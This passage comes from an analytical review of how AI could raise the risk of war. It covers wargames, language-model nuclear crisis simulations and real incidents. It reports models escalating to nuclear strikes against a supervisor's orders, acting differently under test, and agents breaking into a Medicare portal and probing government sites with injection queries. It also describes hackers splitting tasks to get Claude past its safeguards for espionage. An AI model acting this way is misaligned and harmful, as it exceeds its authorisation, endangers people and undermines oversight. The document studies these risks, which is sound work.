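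The players had no good way to test those assumptions, so they could not tell whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly how long any advantage would last, and they lacked an established way for it to work with AI companies. Part of the scenario came close to happening less than a year after the RAND report, when OpenAI proclaimed the AGI era.

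### A war against the wrong enemy

The Robot Insurgency scenario shows how a government might go to war by mistake. A huge cyberattack hits vehicles, robots, water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

Its four sessions had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players. Of these 50 people, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts.

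The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that they would have to respond assertively and try to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would instead need China's help at once to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that the players considered these responses incompatible. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive measures.

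A government that blamed China in the first week could therefore start a confrontation with the country it would need most a week later. The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. These would give investigators time, which may be the most useful thing a government can have when it doesn't know whom to blame.

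### Newer exercises and the games behind AI 2027

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten later sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought AI had fundamentally changed biological warfare or had only made existing threats worse, and on what they thought should count as a reason to retaliate. Their highest priority was better monitoring for outbreaks.

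*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that also used RAND's method. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. These exercises broaden the range of governments involved, but all of those governments are Western.

*AI 2027* drew on tabletop exercises run by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced it. In these games someone plays the AI systems, which is useful because in Intelligence Rising dice rolls determine whether an AI system is safe, and nobody has to work out how a misaligned system might exploit the rivalry between two governments. But the games helped shape the story, so the two are not independent evidence that events would unfold that way.

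### How much the rules decide

In the RAND exercises described here, a script rather than a player determines what China does. The exercises therefore show how Americans argue among themselves in a crisis, but not how a threat and the response to it might escalate. Intelligence Rising has opposing teams, but several of its rules make the patterns that recur in its games more likely.

| What players often did | How the rules may encourage it | A change that would test this |
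|---|---|---|
| Attacked the leader on the last turn | The game ends before they have to live with the consequences | Play several turns after the attack |
| Reached transformative AI together | Published breakthroughs help every team | Make breakthroughs harder to copy |
| Broke agreements | The facilitator may privately offer them the chance | Make them spend a policy action on cheating |
| Formed national blocs | Each company starts with an obvious home government | Add companies from other countries |

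The first of these matters most for the risk of war. A real president who attacks China must expect retaliation, but when a player attacks on the last turn, the facilitator describes the retaliation and the game ends. Players who know that the game is about to end have little reason to accept defeat. Intelligence Rising therefore probably exaggerates how readily governments would attack. It is unclear by how much, because leaders who expected their state to disappear might also feel that they had no future to protect.

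The designers didn't invent the rivalry between America and China, and a game in which nobody wanted to be first would be a poor model of the present. They deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and later found this pace surprisingly accurate, but that doesn't make the game's decisions about war realistic.

The players are another limitation. The facilitators observed that China usually acted more consistently than America and took AI safety at least as seriously. But most people who played China were from Europe or America, and many players felt less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, so the observation mostly reflects how educated Westerners imagine China. The games could miss dangers if real Chinese leaders are more suspicious or more willing to take risks than the players assumed, or exaggerate them if those leaders are less interested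 in a race.

There is also no comparison game without advanced AI. People playing rival powers may attack each other whatever is at stake. To estimate the effect of advanced AI, researchers would need to repeat the game with the same teams and the same dispute over Taiwan, but with AI fixed at its present level.

### What better games would look like

An obvious improvement is to count outcomes across games. Before the first game, researchers could define outcomes such as theft of research, a damaging cyberattack, a conventional attack and nuclear use. Observers who had not designed the game could then record which occurred. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising already have a form for rating eleven themes, but they completed it for only 40 per cent of the games.

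In 2018 the political scientist Reid Pauly published a study of records from American political and military games held between 1958 and 1972. He found that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Comparable records of games about AI would let outsiders check whether players now take greater risks when a decisive technology is at stake.

Counting how often war breaks out in these games would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that observers had recorded a conventional attack in 15 of the 43 games, or 35 per cent. The usual margin of error would put the true rate between about 22 and 50 per cent, without allowing for doubts about whether the players resembled real leaders. Comparing games with and without advanced AI would require many more games. If advanced AI raised the frequency of war from 20 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have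 a good chance of detecting the difference. At the average length of an Intelligence Rising game, those 160 games would take around 750 hours, almost four times as long as the facilitators spent on all 43.

Shorter games would make this more affordable, and researchers could vary one rule at a time. *Red Kraken*, a 2026 analysis of AI and cyber strategy by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends exercises that vary the warning time, the order of attacks, the cooperation of private companies and the risk of escalation. Varying the warning time would be especially useful for studying the danger of war. If players who have a day to decide attack much less often than those who have ten minutes, slowing down military decisions could prevent some wars even if the rivalry continues. Language models can play thousands of games cheaply, but they may not behave like people.

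Chinese players, ideally with government or military experience, would help most in exploring how China might respond. Organisers could hold the games in a neutral country such as Singapore and have the Chinese and American players swap roles halfway through, to show each side how the other imagines it. Serving officials may be unwilling to reveal to rivals how they would act, so retired officials and academics are more realistic candidates. They might still repeat their government's official position, but the American players could at least learn which of their own moves the Chinese players found threatening.

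## Experiments: language models and people in simulated crises

A language model can play through a simulated crisis hundreds of times in a few hours, so researchers can change one condition and see whether the outcome changes. Their experiments mainly concern how likely a crisis is to turn into a war once it has begun.

### How AI could speed up a crisis

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and give leaders less time to decide. That is dangerous because a government's first idea may be a bad one. When American spy planes found Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers initially favoured air strikes. They settled on a naval blockade only after days of argument. The recordings of their meetings run to 43 hours, according to Payne (2026) in *AI Arms and Influence*.

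Speed also makes it harder for enemies to communicate. Ten moves at six hours each take two and a half days, which gives either leader time to send an offer to stop. At one minute each, they take ten minutes. Something similar happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. A five-second halt in one futures market helped to end the fall, but nobody has the authority to impose such a halt on two hostile navies.

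Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is good reason to doubt it. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI systems may overlook things people grasp intuitively, and that adversaries can manipulate these systems. Leaders who don't recognise these limits may rely on AI too heavily, especially if they face large amounts of AI-generated information and have no time to check it. But AI might be less prone than people to emotion and misperception, in which case relying on it could prevent some wars.

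An example with invented numbers shows when deference is harmful. Suppose that officials deciding by themselves would threaten to use nuclear weapons in 5 per cent of serious crises, that a model would recommend such a threat in 20 per cent, and that officials follow the model a quarter of the time. The chance of a threat is then:

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0875

That is nearly 9 per cent instead of 5. If the model recommended a threat in only 2 per cent of crises, the same deference would lower the chance to about 4 per cent. So we need to know what models recommend, what officials would do without them, and how often officials take the advice. Most experiments have measured only what models recommend.

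### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put one language model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models this way, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident.

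All five models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and most did so even when the simulation began without an incident. They tended to build up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most erratic. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out.

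That paper also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 newer models and observed nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not make the models safer. Other researchers have adapted the original simulation to new questions, as in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which examines legal risk, moral harm and regional bias.

These studies don't show whether people would have acted differently. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played through a fictional crisis between America and China, with language models simulating teams in the same crisis. The options did not include nuclear weapons. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*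 only that models can be more aggressive. The second summary is closer to the original study, which also found considerable agreement between models and experts on the broad course to take. The models' choices changed with the scenario, but the models were poor at representing players with different personalities.

In 2025 researchers at CSIS published a benchmark that tested seven language models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A government that switched suppliers could therefore get more hawkish advice without realising it. The advice also depended on the country, and was often less aggressive for China and Russia than for America and Britain.

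### Nuclear crises between models

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two sides led fictional nuclear powers that resemble America and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. Both sides moved simultaneously. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

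Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games reached tactical nuclear use, such as a strike on a military target, and that 76 per cent reached threats of strategic attack. The first figure may be too high because it counts every action ranked at or above "limited nuclear use", including two higher-ranked actions that are only threats. Such threats occurred three times without earlier nuclear use. If these threats occurred in separate games and no strike followed in any of them, the correct figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent.

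A full strategic attack happened three times. Gemini chose one deliberately. The other two were accidental attacks by GPT-5.2, which occurred because the simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. The opponent saw the action but was not told it was an accident. In several games, Claude reasoned that its own accident could be cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

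No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. If two governments followed advice like this, each might make a threat to end the crisis but make it worse instead.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and never beat another model in them. It did so in every game with a deadline, and won six out of eight. However, some of the scenarios with deadlines were far more frightening. In one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

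The deadline was also a number of turns, not a limit on thinking time, and a model went through the same steps on its last turn as on its first. GPT-5.2's change in behavior therefore shows what it did when defeat was close, but is little evidence about rushed decisions. The change resembles the last-turn attacks that people made in Intelligence Rising, where the end of the game also removed any reason to accept a loss.

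### The same question, asked again

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and Scale AI, tested single decisions instead of whole games. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers, and asked each version of a scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject, since Rivera and colleagues list it among the companies building decision systems for the American government, but the results do little to promote such products.

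Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, appearing in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent. Averaging each model's level of aggression would hide this pattern, which matters because the rare extreme answers could cause a catastrophe.

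The answers were also unstable. They matched across all five attempts for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could get opposite advice, and each might think the answer was definitive.

Part of the apparent contradiction between these results and Payne's comes from comparing a share of answers with a share of games. Payne's 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, so an average game contained about 31 decisions by the two players together. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. A 9 per cent chance would produce the reported 95 per cent. Decisions within a game are not independent, but a model that looks restrained in single answers could still be dangerous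 if a government consulted it throughout a long crisis.

The benchmark also covered arms control, where GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time, but they could only answer yes or no. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Much of the apparent hostility to arms control may have come from the lack of a middle option, which would make the refusals a less worrying sign for agreements on AI.

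### Rules, roles and training texts

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. A concession would usually lose territory. Nuclear fighting destroyed forces on both sides, but the rules did not count dead civilians against the winner. The models saw descriptions of the actions without their numerical ranks, but they could see territory change hands. This makes it less surprising that none of them made a concession.

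Two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a less structured game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave models a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them write their own moves and set their own aims. The models avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They launched nuclear strikes only in a third version, in which the same side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

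League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives, so earlier studies may have measured the effect of their rules more than the models' own tendencies. They had only a few runs of each version and say they can't tell which difference from the earlier games mattered. Payne's results are some evidence against their explanation. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Under the same rules, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities in a 16-turn game. Each pairing played only one game, but the rules alone can't account for such a large difference.

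Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal mainly with threats and resolve, and much less with how to back down or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts out of the published record. A model that learns from this material may get a distorted picture of how leaders weigh nuclear war.

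The explanation is plausible, but a general bias towards force doesn't fit all the results. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country without nuclear weapons should try to build them, at least 99 per cent of each model's answers were no. The players that found peaceful ways out in the Livermore games were also language models, trained like the others on large amounts of human writing. Models may learn arguments for escalation from their training texts but use them only in some scenarios.

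Later training might have the opposite effect. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games because developers reward models for answers that people judge helpful and harmless. He thinks such training raises the pressure needed to make a model escalate but does not rule escalation out. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this without more information about the training.

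The roles may also have contributed. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, and models playing that leader repeatedly praised unpredictability. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style. This shows that the roles didn't determine everything, but a game with two cautious leaders might still have gone differently.

Pauly found that human players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons in wargames, even though they were in no real danger. People may bring their ordinary fears and moral habits into a game. A model has no family to lose and will not have to live in a ruined country, and this lack of fear may explain why the models crossed the nuclear threshold so readily. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which wargames that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use, possibly because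 the software ignored moral costs.

Models may also behave differently when they appear to be in a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) gives a related finding in its title. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. A refusal in a test might not protect anyone in a crisis, since a military customer could ask for a version that answers such questions.

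Researchers have varied some of these conditions directly, with effects of very different sizes.

| What changed | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentences about a threat to survival and a strategic nuclear strike | Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear options rose significantly for three of eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points |
| The country receiving advice | Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for America |
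| "None of the above" added to escalation questions | Jensen and colleagues | Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers |
| Reasoning in Japanese instead of English | Touchent | Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often |
| A scenario with a deadline | Payne | GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 100 per cent of games instead of 17 |
| An explicit objective for one side | League and Dawson | Nuclear strikes appeared, in a handful of runs |

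GPT-5.2 was tested in both the benchmark and Payne's games. In the benchmark, the alarming sentences raised the rate at which it chose nuclear options by only 4 percentage points. Its behaviour changed far more in the games, where it could face defeat by an active opponent. Alarming language may therefore matter less than the prospect of defeat, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

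The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model's recommendations of more nuclear threats for Pakistan may just reflect Pakistani policy. A quarter of a sample of answers for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A model that accurately reflects each country's doctrine could be a useful adviser, but if it exaggerates North Korea's aggressiveness, it might lead that country's enemies to expect an attack that isn't coming.

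### How people respond to machines

Reckless advice from a model does little harm if nobody follows it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied when people rely on AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could revise their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people who knew more.

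If officials behave the same way, a short introductory course could do more harm than no course. But the participants were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging whether a rival is preparing for war. An official will usually have an opinion about the rival already, and might accept advice that agrees with it and dismiss the rest. The experiment shows that over-reliance happens, but does not measure how often a cabinet would follow a model in a crisis.

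Replacing crews with machines could also make incidents easier to settle. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals respond to an enemy shooting down one of their aircraft. Groups that lost a drone escalated less than groups that lost a plane with a crew. However, the drones had human pilots on the ground, and the experiment did not test how people respond when a machine kills someone. If an autonomous weapon killed sailors, their government would have to decide whether to believe the enemy's claim of a malfunction.

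Even a government that understands the danger of automating nuclear launches may be tempted to do it in a confrontation. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible if an automated system would carry it out. The participants included British members of parliament. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order a launch, but an automated system would launch without waiting for that order. It can therefore also let a false alarm start a nuclear war.

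### From a simulated crisis to a real one

There is no public evidence that any government lets a language model decide on nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control. A more realistic danger is that staff use a model to summarise intelligence or draft options. A president could then make every decision personally but still choose from a list that a model had largely written.

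Nuclear threats are the main concern here, because models recommend them much more often than nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues warn that tools which suggest threats so readily could make them seem normal. But they did not test their scenarios on human experts, so we don't know whether a rate of 8 to 22 per cent is high. Military staffs also prepare nuclear options without AI. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, but their crisis had no nuclear options and the models they tested are now several generations old.

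Panda and Reddie object that we can learn about models from games between them, but very little about wars that people control. League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems may come to make decisions about war together. Panda and Reddie are right that these games are a poor guide to what human leaders would do, since a high rate of nuclear use among models doesn't imply a similar rate among presidents. But once officials ask a model for advice, its tendencies can influence what the government does, so they are worth measuring even if no human leader shares them.

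Researchers would have to measure how aggressive a model's advice is in the system that officials use, because an army would add its own documents, instructions and tools, and any of these could change the advice. Developers have also replaced many of the models in these experiments, and their successors may be more or less aggressive.

The models' inconsistent answers are probably a more lasting problem than the tendencies of any one model. A staff with enough time can ask a model the same question five times, notice that the answers conflict and look for better evidence, but a staff with ten minutes may ask only once and not learn that the answers vary. Time pressure and automation bias could therefore make each other worse, although no experiment described here tested them together on officials.

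The experiments provide the least evidence about machine-speed escalation. All the games between models proceed in turns, and none requires human leaders to intervene while automated systems react to each other within seconds. The argument that machines could escalate faster than leaders can stop them still rests on reasoning and on comparisons with systems such as the stock market. How much the argument matters depends on how many steps governments have automated between detecting an attack and responding to it.

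## Observation: AI in recent wars and in incidents between states

Since 2022 armies have used AI to steer drones, sort intelligence and choose targets. In 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, such as searching websites, entered government computer systems without permission. Unlike players in a game, the governments involved could lose soldiers, territory and elections. But nobody can rerun these wars without AI, so it is much easier to see how AI changed the fighting than whether it changed the chance of war.

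### Drones in Ukraine and target lists in Gaza

Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told the New York Times in 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine. People pilot most of these drones by video link, which the enemy can jam. AI software can lock onto the target and steer the drone through the last part of its flight, even if the pilot has lost the signal. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

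An army needs nearly seven drones on average for each hit at a hit rate of 15 per cent, and fewer than two at 75 per cent. That is a large gain for a single unit, but both sides developed the technology, and the front still moved slowly from early 2023 to the end of 2025.

In Gaza, Israel used software to produce lists of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that one system had generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of 2021, while intelligence officers used to find about 50 a year. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers, that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He wrote that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli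 military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

On 28 February 2026 America and Israel attacked Iran. American forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's model Claude and combined satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and other data to recommend targets. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that people still made the decision to fire, and counts about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and more than 2,000 targets in six days. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites the Washington Post's figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* gives the American Central Command's count of more than 6,000 by the third week, and O'Connor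 (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000.

If these figures count the same things, the pace fell from 1,000 targets on the first day to about 200 a day for the rest of the first week, then averaged roughly 450 a day for the rest of the month. Planners usually prepare the opening targets of an air war long in advance, so the first day is a poor measure of what AI added, though most reports lead with that figure. The later pace is a better measure because by then the Americans had to keep finding new targets.

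Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the opening attack was twice the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to NDTV. America managed half that scale 23 years earlier without anything like Maven, and better weapons or planning with Israel may explain some of the increase. AI probably saved more labour than this comparison suggests. Money.bg reports that Maven lets about 20 people do work that once took 2,000 analysts, but Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* traces this ratio to exercises before the war, where conditions were easier.

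On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Money.bg puts it at more than 165 people. According to preliminary American findings, outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency were to blame. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, so it is unclear whether AI caused the mistake, failed to catch it or only reduced the time a person had to catch it. Deadly targeting mistakes also happen without AI, as when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people.

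Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can make the same errors happen faster. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a similar view from a Ukrainian drone developer, who saw Minab as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Better software could reduce these errors, but Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that it did when American forces first tried Maven in Somalia. Civilian harm rose there after Maven was introduced, though the rise alone does not show that Maven caused it.

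The strikes did not end the war. Iran was still attacking American forces in late November, and few oil tankers risked the Strait of Hormuz. O'Connor writes that Cooper had reportedly warned Washington in July that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. AI had helped America strike its targets quickly, but destroying them did not make Iran give in.

America also found it hard to stop using the system. Hours before the attack, President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's technology because the company refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon kept using Claude and said it depended on the model too heavily to remove it mid-conflict, according to Money.bg. A government that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a model during a war would face the same difficulty.

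### Did AI help to start, widen or stop any of these wars?

There is no well-documented case of a government starting, widening or ending a war because an AI system advised it to. Russia invaded Ukraine nine months before the release of ChatGPT, over a years-old dispute. The war in Gaza began with an attack by Hamas that Israel's sophisticated surveillance failed to prevent. America had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

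Iran is the most plausible case of indirect influence. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not go as expected. If American officials held this belief before February, AI may have made war more attractive to them by leading them to expect quick success. RAND lists a similar danger among its six pathways. But Feldstein was explaining why the war went badly, not why it began, and governments have often expected quick victories without AI, as America did in Iraq in 2003. To settle the question, historians would need records showing what officials heard about Maven before the attack and whether it changed anyone's mind.

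The number of wars is also a poor guide to AI's effect. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. Most were civil wars, many in poor countries whose armies had little advanced AI. AI use and the number of wars both rose in these years, but so did many other things, including hostility between the great powers.

The absence of a war caused by AI is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI created a 1 per cent chance each year of a war between great powers, the chance of getting through five years without one would be 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, it would be 99.5 per cent. Five years without such a war are therefore almost equally likely in both cases and should hardly change anyone's view of which is right. They don't even rule out very high risks with much confidence,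 since a yearly chance of 45 per cent would still leave a 5 per cent chance of avoiding such a war for five years. AI systems have also changed so much since 2022 that the early years may be a poor guide to the next five.

So far AI has clearly made it faster to find and attack targets, and it has probably allowed larger attacks with the same staff. It has not obviously made wars shorter. None of these wars was fought directly between two great powers, which is the kind of war most likely to kill hundreds of millions of people.

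### A spying campaign run mostly by a model

States can also use AI for hostile acts against other countries in peacetime. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, but China denied it.

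The hackers told Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test, and divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each attack. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

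Outside experts criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical detail for others to verify its account. The company also had a commercial interest in appearing powerful and vigilant. But it is unlikely to have invented the account, because publishing it meant admitting that someone had misused its product.

Espionage between rivals is routine and rarely leads to war. The main change is that each attack needs less labour, so a team that once attacked one organisation may now be able to attack many. Governments would then find more intruders in their networks and have less time to work out what each one wants. People chose the targets in this campaign, but in 2026 AI agents got into government systems that nobody had told them to attack.

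### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents that a minister tabled in Australia's parliament. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. Early on 19 June the model tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

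According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and credentials, and created new files. It did not access any patient records.

OpenAI's staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company told Australia only on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for public tip-offs. Officials read it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard after nine days, about three months after the break-in. The email also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The company's later account contradicts this, so a government that relied on the email would have underestimated what happened.

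Some experts doubted that it was a hack. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's own code sent visitors to a page that needed no password. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, could not see why an agent reading a website deserved so much attention. Three days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that its models had accessed government sites in ways they were not authorised to. An open page may explain how the agent reached the server, but the agent also ran commands there, which goes well beyond reading a website.

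### Probing American and Canadian sites

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found traces of similar behaviour in public web records. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a site of the American Department of Education on 17 June. One request added the condition "1=1", which is always true, to a database query. A badly protected database would have returned everything it held, but the attempt failed. The agents were apparently trying to answer a question from a web research test about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils who had reported racial harassment.

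Agents also probed the sites of the White House, the Department of War and several other federal and state bodies, often in unintended ways that stopped short of hacking. In Canada, 13 of 899 requests to the national archives contained attempted attacks, seemingly in a search for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues found no case of the agents obtaining non-public information, and they do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

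OpenAI confirmed two American incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Its agents had used login details they found online to collect public data from the Census Bureau, and had posted public data from the financial regulator on a forum. OpenAI was still investigating the incident at the Department of Education, but said that none of the three amounted to a breach.

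The agents in the American incidents acted against OpenAI's intentions, but OpenAI could still stop them. This was misalignment and poor supervision rather than loss of control, although Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, called the incidents "another example of a loss of human control" in CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. It is worrying that the company took weeks or months to learn what its agents had done.

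### How a government could mistake an agent for an enemy

After the Australian breach, a commentary in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) warned that AI systems could commit hostile acts without a political decision. For such an act to start a war, a government would have to notice the intrusion, blame another state, conclude that an attack was coming and respond before anyone corrected the mistake.

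Identifying the source is hard. Agents reached the Department of Education's site through a Portuguese web archive, so the site's records would probably have pointed to Portugal. Transluce linked the traffic to OpenAI partly because more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", but now that this is public, any hacker can add the same tag. A security officer looking at the server would see a foreign machine trying to break into a government database, but would not see the school counsellor question that explains the agents' purpose.

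An example with invented numbers shows what stray agents do to a warning. Suppose that during a crisis analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is preparing to attack. They then find an intruder in a military supply system. If the rival is preparing an attack, the chance of such an intrusion is 50 per cent, and if it isn't, the chance is 5 per cent. The probability that an attack is coming rises to:

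(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71

If stray AI agents raise the chance of an innocent intrusion from 5 to 25 per cent, the correct probability falls to 33 per cent. Analysts who know about the agents should be less alarmed by each intrusion, but those who don't will still arrive at 71 per cent and will face false alarms five times as often.

Because stray AI agents are known to exist, a state whose hackers are discovered while it prepares an attack can blame the intrusion on a company's agent. The victim would need the company's records to check the excuse, and a company in a rival country might not hand them over.

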